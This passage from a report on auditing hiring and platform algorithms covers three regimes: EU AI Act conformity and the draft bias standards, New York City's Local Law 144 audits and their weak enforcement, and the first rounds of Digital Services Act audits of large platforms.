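3. It checks that the way it designed the tool, and the way it plans to monitor it, match the documentation.

The seller then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the tool and registers it in the EU database. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor. A CV tool's CE mark is therefore based on an internal audit, which has the usual conflict of interest, although the seller risks a fine if its declaration is wrong.

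Some tools will be exempt from these steps for years. A seller that puts its tool on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model to new customers without meeting the new requirements, until it makes a significant change to the design. Software companies change their products often, so the length of the exemption will depend largely on which changes count as significant. The rule also gives sellers a reason to launch early and delay redesigns, even those that would reduce bias.

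### What the employer must do, and who monitors the tool

As the deployer, the warehouse operator must follow the seller's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the tool. If the operator controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative.

Some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private warehouse operator is exempt, but a public employment agency like Barcelona's would need to do the assessment if it used the CV tool. The agency would describe how and how often it planned to use the tool, who might be affected, what harm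 they could suffer, who would oversee the tool and how people could complain. It would then notify the national authority.

The 2026 regulation lets deployers reuse parts of any impact assessment they have already written under the GDPR and requires the Commission's AI Office to write a template. This should save time, but a form can also encourage staff to merely fill in boxes. A guide by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, summarised in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), recommends involving the people who may be affected. In Amsterdam, the strongest objections to Smart Check came from a council of welfare recipients.

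For as long as the tool is in use, the seller must collect and analyse data on how it performs. The seller must also report serious incidents to the authorities, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Commission was going to impose a standard monitoring plan. Under the 2026 regulation, it will instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. Sellers will be able to adapt their monitoring to their products, but authorities may find it harder to compare sellers' results.

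### Harmonised standards

Providers may meet the Act's requirements in any way they can justify, but harmonised standards are meant to make this easier. These are European technical standards written at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a harmonised standard, anyone who follows it has a presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then have the burden of proving that a system does not comply.

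The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), dates the request to May 2023. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations that accepted it, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They then agreed on a shortcut, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. If national members approve a draft at the public enquiry stage, it can skip the final vote, and the drafters address comments in the next version.

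The draft on quality management failed at that stage in January 2026. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, reports that the draft won the support of too few national members and too little of the population-weighted vote, and drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC published a revised version, EN 18286, by the end of July. The Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was nearly three and a half years after the request, and no other standard for the Act had been cited by late October. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists the standards on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias as still under development.

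CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it says "This standard changes everything." EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires a quality management system. If the seller of the CV tool follows the standard, authorities will presume that the seller's quality system is adequate, but not that the tool's data meet Article 10 or that the tool treats women fairly.

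A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission concluded that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. The two standards are easy to confuse because CEN and CENELEC have also considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. ETUC explains that the adopted standard would not be a harmonised one.

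Outsiders have questioned whether standards bodies, which are not parliaments, should settle matters of fundamental rights. These bodies draft standards confidentially, and the experts involved often work for companies with an interest in the result. In September 2025 the EU's Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness in AI standards. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025), the inquiry followed a civil society organisation's complaint that standards bodies do not have to publish information about the individuals involved. The European Ombudsman's case file shows that the organisation had also asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and one working group's minutes.

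Some legal questions are also hard to standardise. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, who leads the group drafting the data standard, explains why the group left out the rule on using sensitive data to look for bias. Davenport asks how anyone could standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

### The draft standard on bias

The most important draft standard for bias audits is prEN 18283, where "pr" means provisional. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, it defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and algorithm design. DIN dates the published draft to November 2026. DIN's summary covers only the scope, so the best public account of the requirements is an opinion article, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026).

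Napolitano describes a procedure that the seller of the CV tool might follow like this:

1. It identifies the groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age.
2. It chooses a metric for each risk and justifies it. The draft acknowledges that a system can't do well on every metric at once. The seller might choose equal true-positive rates.
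3. It fixes its tolerances before testing. For example, it might accept a gap of up to 5 percentage points.
4. It tests the data and the tool's output.
5. It records all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

If the tolerance isn't set before testing, a seller that finds a gap of 7 points can easily cheat by claiming it had always considered 8 acceptable.

Napolitano adds that the seller has to show that the system is acceptable, instead of assuming it is until someone proves otherwise. This makes a large difference when samples are small, and it means a seller gains nothing from testing too few people. Suppose the tool selects 80 of 100 qualified men and 77 of 100 qualified women. The gap is 3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −8 to 14. An ordinary significance test would find no evidence of bias, but the seller has not shown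 that the gap is below 5 points, because the true figure could well be 10. If the tool selects 4,000 of 5,000 men and 3,850 of 5,000 women, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.6. The gap is now statistically significant, but the seller has shown that it is within the 5-point tolerance.

Letting the seller choose the tolerance is a weakness, because even the small sample would pass with a limit of 15 points. A related draft on risk management has the same weakness. According to BSI's summary, it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide for Europe's national equality bodies, lists ambiguous thresholds among the challenges they still face.

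The draft's definition of bias could also cause problems. DIN's summary includes bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer according to their specification of the system. If the specification requires the CV tool to mark down employment gaps, a seller might argue that the resulting disparity is intended and therefore outside the standard. Under discrimination law, however, a deliberate criterion can still cause indirect discrimination.

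According to Napolitano, providers must test data and output, but the draft standard only recommends testing real-world outcomes. The CV tool that recommends 50 men and 50 women would therefore pass, even if recruiters went on to interview 45 of the men and 35 of the women. The practical reason for this choice is that providers often can't see whom employers interview. But a provider could then meet the standard without learning whether the tool's users discriminate.

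Applicants will not see the bias profile either. They have some rights to an explanation of a decision, but no right to know which metric the seller chose or how large a gap it accepted. Equality bodies can obtain documents through the national authority that supervises AI systems, but they first need a reason to ask. Napolitano points to Facebook's job adverts, which equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found discriminatory in 2025. In France, 93 per cent of the people who saw adverts for preschool teachers were women, although the adverts did not target either sex. The cases began with an investigation by Global Witness, a campaign group, rather than a disclosure by Facebook's owner.

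### Meeting a standard without meeting its goals

Nobody can yet know how audits under the European standards will turn out, but US forensic laboratories have worked with an audit standard since 2020. They use probabilistic genotyping software to analyse DNA from crime scenes, which often comes from several people. An analyst enters data from the sample and from a suspect, along with an estimate of how many people contributed, and the program calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA data would be 1,000 times as probable if the suspect had contributed as they would be if a stranger had. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in March 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 cases.

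A laboratory has to test the software with its own equipment before using it in criminal cases. One purpose is to find the limits within which it works reliably, such as the largest number of contributors or the smallest amount of DNA. Federal judges have excluded results from samples outside these limits. The standard for the tests is ASB 018, from the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences.

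Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, treated these tests as audits and studied five public reports of them. They found that all five could count as compliant with the formal requirements of ASB 018. Then they worked out the standard's aims and looked for practices that fell short of them.

They found shortfalls at every stage, from the choice of what to test to the final report. The standard's drafters wanted tests of the whole system, including the people who use it, but the audits mostly measured the software. The drafters also wanted laboratories to restrict their use of the software where it had failed, but the audits avoided describing errors as failures and set no such restrictions. Although the standard emphasises documentation that outsiders can evaluate, the reports left out details needed to verify their claims.

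Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the wording. ASB 018 leaves important concepts undefined, and laboratories can follow its instructions to "address" or "consider" certain factors with little or no testing. The standard also treats the parts of an audit separately, so a laboratory can measure errors in one part and never use them to set limits in another. The drafting process followed national rules on openness, balance and consensus, but these did not prevent the problem.

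The study is small and relies on published reports, which may omit tests that laboratories carried out. One of the researchers works for a company that consults on DNA evidence. The study does not show that the software gave wrong answers in court, and it concerns reliability, not bias between groups. But a few cases are enough to establish its main point, that an audit can satisfy a standard and still be inadequate. Compliance can also make an audit more persuasive than it should be. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the software's results. The presumption of conformity could have a similar effect in Europe if a harmonised standard is weak.

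Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do what, the minimum work required and the steps that connect a test to a decision. They also want people other than the intended users to help write the standards, because users tend to prefer flexibility. If Napolitano describes the draft on bias correctly, it follows the first recommendation fairly well, since it requires certain tests and makes providers set a tolerance beforehand. It resembles ASB 018 on outcomes, because a provider can examine the software and ignore the people who use it.

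### The case for standards

Without standards, each company would define its own audit, and the results would be hard to compare. One seller might report an impact ratio of 0.85 for interviews and another 0.85 for job offers, at different cutoffs. A common procedure would require both to record their groups, metrics and tolerances in the same form. It would still allow different metrics, which is probably right because fairness measures can conflict. Employers would still have to rely on what the seller tells them, but the Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include its performance for particular groups where appropriate.

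Standards can also lower costs. For a seller with five employees, following a list of requirements is cheaper than paying lawyers to interpret the Act, and hundreds of employers can rely on the same documentation. CEN-CENELEC argues that harmonised standards create legal certainty and turn regulation into practices that engineers can use. This is plausible, but the claim comes from the organisations that write the standards, and EN 18286 is too new for anyone to have measured the savings. The 2026 regulation does attribute part of the heavier-than-expected compliance burden to the delay in standards.

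The best argument for precise standards is that they make legal duties easier to enforce. An inspector will struggle to prove that a company broke a rule requiring only "fairness", but can much more easily prove that a bias profile is missing or that someone changed a tolerance after seeing the results. Companies that break the Act's rules on high-risk systems face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. National authorities cannot impose these fines for hiring tools until December 2027, and after that fines will depend on whether they have the staff to examine the files.

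## New York City's compulsory bias audits

The EU's fines for hiring tools are still a year away, but New York City has required employers to audit such tools since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the city's Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. Researchers have since collected the audits that employers published, and the state has examined how well the city enforces the law.

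### Which tools count

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that such a tool uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to make a prediction or classification, and that it substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. This includes tools that only screen applicants, but not tools that search a database for people to invite, because those people have not yet applied. The job must be at an office in the city at least part time, or be a remote job attached to a city office.

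According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool "substantially assists" a decision when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from human judgment or other evidence.

Suppose a recruiter at the warehouse operator decides whom to interview using the CV tool's score, their own reading of the CV and the applicant's years of experience. The operator needs an audit if the score counts for 40 per cent of the decision and the other two criteria for 30 per cent each, but not if the score and the recruiter's reading count for 35 per cent each, even though the software gives applicants the same scores in both cases.

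Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that the law gives nobody a formal way to challenge that decision. They found one employer that had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not apply to its tool. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on software, but that is not enough to exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that counts for more than any other factor.

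### What the employer must publish

An employer must have an independent auditor carry out a bias audit before it uses a covered tool and every year afterwards. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates a "scoring rate", the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then calculates impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The law does not require figures for age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

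The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the summary must include the audit date, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, each group's rates and ratios, the number of people whose group was unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice and explain in it how to request an accommodation. It does not have to offer a human review unless another law requires one.

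Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so the warehouse operator could publish a ratio of 0.6 for women and keep using the tool without breaking that law. Other discrimination laws still apply, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, handles complaints under the city's own discrimination law. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions, but it does not require them to commission an audit (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

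Using the median can also make a tool look fairer than it is in practice, because many employers set a stricter cutoff. If the two groups in the earlier bell-curve example were the same size and their averages were only 0.2 standard deviations apart, the published audit would show only group B's ratio at the median, 0.85, although the ratio would be 0.69 at a cutoff that admits the top tenth of group A.

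### An audit report from 2026

Eightfold AI sells software that rates how well a candidate fits a job, from zero to five stars in half-star steps. Its *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) presents BABL AI's March 2026 audit of ratings from 2024 and 2025. Eightfold ran the tests and BABL AI checked them, as Lam and colleagues recommend. The main figures follow.

| Group | Impact ratio | At or above the median | Candidates (millions) |
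|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.000 | 62.8% | 10.4 |
| Men | 0.962 | 60.5% | 13.4 |
| Gender unknown | Excluded | Excluded | 75.0 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.000 | 67.2% | 2.1 |
| Black | 0.965 | 64.8% | 2.2 |
| White | 0.964 | 64.8% | 5.3 |
| Asian | 0.938 | 63.0% | 4.9 |
| Race or ethnicity unknown | Excluded | Excluded | 85.6 |

Three smaller racial groups had ratios of about 0.98. Among combinations of sex and race, Asian women had the lowest ratio, 0.880 relative to Hispanic women. BABL AI gave the model a "pass" for disparate impact, governance and risk assessment. It used its own framework for these verdicts, since the city's law has no pass mark. The report leaves open whether the law covers the model.

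The ratios are reassuring for the records they cover, but the gender ratios exclude about 76 per cent of records and the race ratios about 85 per cent. The figures also evidently combine many employers and jobs, so they provide little information about any one employer or job.

More than 60 per cent of every group scored "at or above the median", when one would expect about half. Ties are one possible reason, because a scale with only 11 values puts many people exactly on the median. The city's rule counts only people above the median, which can change the result. If 40 of 100 men scored above the median and 22 exactly on it, while 30 of 100 women scored above it and 30 on it, the women's ratio would be 0.97 with ties counted and 0.75 without them. Another possible reason is that people who state their gender score higher than people who don't, which would make the missing records a more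 serious problem.

### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

Eightfold published its results prominently, but most employers have published nothing that an applicant could find. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each search. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

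The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have put the report somewhere the students did not look. It might also never have heard of the law, or be hiding a bad result. Nobody outside the company can tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city.

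The 5 per cent figure is also a poor estimate for New York employers in general, because the sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates or ran popular internships. The researchers also added employers they knew from an earlier search for audits, which probably raised the figure.

There is some evidence that employers hide unfavourable audits. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool. By September 2024 a public tracker listed 25 companies that had posted reports, including two that had later removed them, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers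 to Step Back* (2024).

An employer with a bad result has a financial reason not to publish it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would give the plaintiffs their first piece of evidence. The federal government is less likely to sue since its retreat from disparate impact, but applicants still can.

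The published impact ratios were mostly high, as one would expect if employers hold back the low ones. Some of the 18 employers posted the same report, so there were only 13 different reports, containing 386 ratios. Only nine ratios were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues give the share above 0.8 as 96 per cent, although nine out of 386 would make it 98 per cent. They call this a share of audit reports, but it must be a share of ratios, because no whole number of reports out of 13 makes 96 per cent. The distinction matters because reports averaged about 30 ratios each, so a tool could do badly for one group and still add 29 good ratios to the total.

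### What 116 audits contained

The results look much less favourable when counted by audit. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits because some reports covered several tools or jobs. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios were for racial groups or combinations of race and sex, none for men or women as a whole.

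This does not mean that half of the tools discriminate, because an audit may compare more than a dozen combinations of race and sex, some with few applicants, and the impact ratio for one of them may fall below 0.8 by chance. The city does not require a test of statistical significance, which would help readers judge whether chance explains a low ratio. But the result shows that Wright and colleagues' 96 per cent is a poor guide to how often an audit contains a warning sign.

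Some audits used invented data. The city allows "test data" when an employer has too few records of its own for a statistically significant audit, and requires only an explanation of where the data came from. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16 per cent of reports used test data, 75 per cent used records of real applicants, and the rest did not make clear which they used. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which gives every group about the same result regardless of how the real tool behaves. Another audit reported exactly the same selection rate for every group.

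Real records can be uninformative too, because the law lets employers pool them. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. For example, ten employers with equal numbers of applicants might pool their data. Nine select 40 per cent of both men and women, while the tenth selects 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. In the pooled data, the women's rate is 38 per cent and the ratio of that rate to the men's is 0.95. The tenth employer can post that ratio on its website even though its own is 0.5.

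Readers usually could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools from HireVue that seemed to contain results from the same analysis. In 86 per cent of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish. In 62 per cent, they could not tell which job the tool was for. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition because each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate.

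Tools are also hard to follow over time. Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had erased the old report by posting the new one at the same web address.

### How much missing data could matter

The most common defect was missing information about applicants. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in a few audits this was true of more than half the applicants. *Towards Using AI Bias Audits As Inputs For Red Teaming and Performance* (Ogbanufe, 2026) found that the share of applicants with missing information ranged from under 3 per cent to over 50 per cent. The city forbids auditors from filling the gap by guessing from names.

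An auditor can still calculate how far the missing people could change a result. Gerchick and colleagues do this by assuming that everyone whose group is unknown belongs to the group in question. If n is the number of known members, s the number of them whom the tool selected, and x the number of unknown applicants, then

lowest possible selection rate = s / (n + x)

highest possible selection rate = (s + x) / (n + x)

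The first rate applies if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the second applies if it selected them all. Dividing each rate by the most selected group's rate gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose the CV tool selected 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black, the highest selection rate for any group was 0.5, and another 40 applicants were of unknown race. The published impact ratio would be 1. But the selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 50/140, or 0.357, if all 40 were Black and rejected, and as high as 90/140, or 0.643, if all 40 were Black and selected. Dividing these rates by 0.5 gives a ratio anywhere from 0.71 to 1.29, so the tool might or might not pass the four-fifths rule.

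In the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70 per cent of the ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. They also calculated the ranges assuming that the missing applicants are divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. If Black applicants were a quarter of the known applicants in the example, they would be 10 of the 40 missing ones, and the range would narrow to between 0.91 and 1.09. Under this assumption, 28 per cent of the ratios had a lower bound below 0.8.

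Both percentages describe a worst case in which the tool rejected every missing member of the group, so they don't estimate how many tools have a true ratio below 0.8. The calculation also leaves the top group's rate unchanged, although some of the missing people may belong to that group, so the real range could be wider.

Employers could settle much of this uncertainty without asking anyone's race, because they know how many applicants of unknown race the tool selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing those results. Suppose the tool selected 16 of the 40 unknown applicants. In the worst case, all 24 it rejected were Black and none of the 16 it selected were, which gives Black applicants a selection rate of 50/124 and a ratio of 0.81. In the best case, only the 16 it selected were Black, and the ratio is 1.14. With this one extra number in the report, readers could see that the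 tool passes even in the worst case, provided the top group's rate stays at 0.5.

Without that number, applying the formula to the 75 million records of unknown gender in Eightfold's audit puts the men's ratio anywhere between 0.15 and 1.50. The extremes are implausible, but the published figure of 0.962 looks more precise than it is.

### Who checks the employers

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to find violations. This was unlikely to work well because applicants seldom know that software rejected them. The department's guide asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which they probably would not know if the employer had illegally failed to notify them.

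In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper, the review called the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's complaint line, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company, gives the figure as nine of 12 calls and says that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. In one test, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

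The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Some companies may have had several problems, so this does not mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law.

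The department took its 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, the institutions behind the two studies above, so all 32 had already published an audit. Neither count of problems, one or 17, covers employers that use a covered tool and publish nothing, who are presumably the worst offenders. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

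According to Timko and Schmidt, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask the city's technology office for help. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the problems the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

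### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since become more assertive in general. It has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the city's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

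However, no confirmed fine or lawsuit under Local Law 144 was publicly known by early December 2026. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote their paper, and Cunningham and Witt still described enforcement as "quiet" in August 2026. The IT company claims in its blog post that the department issued its first penalties in late 2025, but it names no employer and cites no source. The department may have settled some cases privately. Meanwhile, New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a report on how these tools affect employees.

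More inspections alone would not fix the law's coverage, because an employer can still argue that its tool counts for no more than the recruiter's opinion and so falls outside the law. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before they use a tool, and want the city to publish all the audits in one place. Together, these changes would let an inspector compare a vendor's customer list with the register and identify employers that had not registered an audit.

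Connecticut has adopted a law that borrows from New York City's but does not require a bias audit. From October 2027, employers will have to tell applicants which tool they use, what it is for and what data it analyses. They can choose whether to test the tool for bias, and a court may consider any such testing if an applicant sues.

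## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the EU

New York's audits compare groups of job applicants, so they can't detect harm that spreads across a whole population, such as the misogyny that Sandvig and colleagues feared YouTube's recommendations might encourage. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main law that requires audits for this kind of harm. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission's list of these services includes Facebook, TikTok, Amazon and Google Search. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine.

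### The yearly cycle

Each year, a platform goes through five steps:

1. It assesses the "systemic risks" of its service (Article 34). These are the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, damage to elections and public debate, and harm to health and wellbeing, including gender-based violence. The platform must consider how its recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees, affect these risks.
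2. It takes "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks (Article 35).
3. It pays an independent auditor to check its compliance with these two duties and dozens of others, such as handling complaints promptly (Article 37).
4. It answers the auditor's recommendations in an implementation report, and gives its reasons if it rejects any.
5. It publishes the risk assessment, the audit and its answer, minus confidential details (Article 42).

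A platform must also assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a critical impact before it launches the feature.

### Opinions and rules for auditors

For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". According to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), anything less than "positive" must come with specific recommendations and a deadline. An auditor who lacks the evidence to decide can issue a disclaimer of opinion, as in financial auditing.

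The Commission added more detailed rules in a delegated regulation. Platforms must verify their auditor's skills and independence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) lists the main tests of independence. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and can't serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

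Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", which means having enough evidence to state that the platform complies. The weaker standard, "limited assurance", would only require them to state that they had found no sign of a breach. *Addressing the regulatory gap* found that the draft rules have auditors consider three risks when planning their work. Inherent risk comes from the nature of the service, control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks miss a problem, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too.

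Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Doing Audits Right?* that detection risk depends heavily on sample size, which auditors must justify. If a platform mishandles 2 per cent of users' reports of illegal posts, a random sample of 25 reports has a 60 per cent chance of containing no mishandled ones. The auditor would need a sample of about 150 to be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one.

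The regulation is less demanding about algorithms. Auditors must analyse them but only have to test them if "reasonable doubts" remain, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025).

### Results since 2024

In the first round, published in late 2024, three large accounting firms did 17 of the 19 audits. According to Zornetta's list, EY did ten, Deloitte four and KPMG three. X (formerly Twitter) chose FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia chose Holistic AI.

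The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in how people view the audit system.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 84% | 83% |
| Duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
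| Duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 of the 19 first-round reports as negative, while KPMG's percentage works out to 16. On either count, the overall verdict is a poor guide to how fully a platform complied, because a few failures can make a report negative despite dozens of passes. Apple's App Store, for example, got a negative report in the first round even though it fully met 77 of its 81 applicable duties.

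The improvement in the second round is also hard to interpret, because a platform's figures can improve without any improvement in its service. KPMG's three percentages for duties add up to 100, so they evidently leave out duties that the auditor declined to judge. In the first round, FTI found X non-compliant with nine duties. X then replaced FTI with BDO, which gave no negative opinions on individual duties but declined to judge those that the Commission was investigating.

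Wikipedia went from meeting every duty in the first round to having the highest share of negative opinions in the second. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty in the article, so one failure could count several times.

The third round began to appear in November 2026 and is still incomplete. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their protection of children with the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

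### Duties that auditors declined to judge

Zornetta's table of first-round results lists 39 cases in which a platform failed a duty and 110 in which auditors gave no verdict. In 57 of the 110, including 30 at Booking.com, the evidence was inconclusive. In the other 53, the Commission was already investigating. Zornetta finds fewer failures than KPMG, perhaps because the two classify partial compliance differently.

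Auditors reached no conclusion on some of the most important duties. For Facebook, EY gave no opinion on 14 duties, including those to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect minors and avoid manipulative design. KPMG left six duties out of its TikTok audit. For 17 per cent of platforms, auditors in the second round still reached no conclusion on the duty to reduce systemic risks.

EY explained that the Commission might hold significant evidence that EY had not seen. The European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms, had recommended this approach. Holznagel objects that Article 37 contains no such exception, and that EY itself reported Facebook's full cooperation. This objection is persuasive because the Commission could hold unseen evidence about any platform, and an auditor can always give an opinion on the available evidence and mention the investigation.

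*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that FTI, which audited X, was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on the systemic-risk duties. X had presented its policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people purely as a safeguard, and FTI thought X should also have considered whether the policy created risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about the law and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X changed auditors the following year.

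### How auditors tested recommender systems

The Act requires platforms to let users influence what the recommender shows them, and to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors checked these and related duties at four platforms in the first round.

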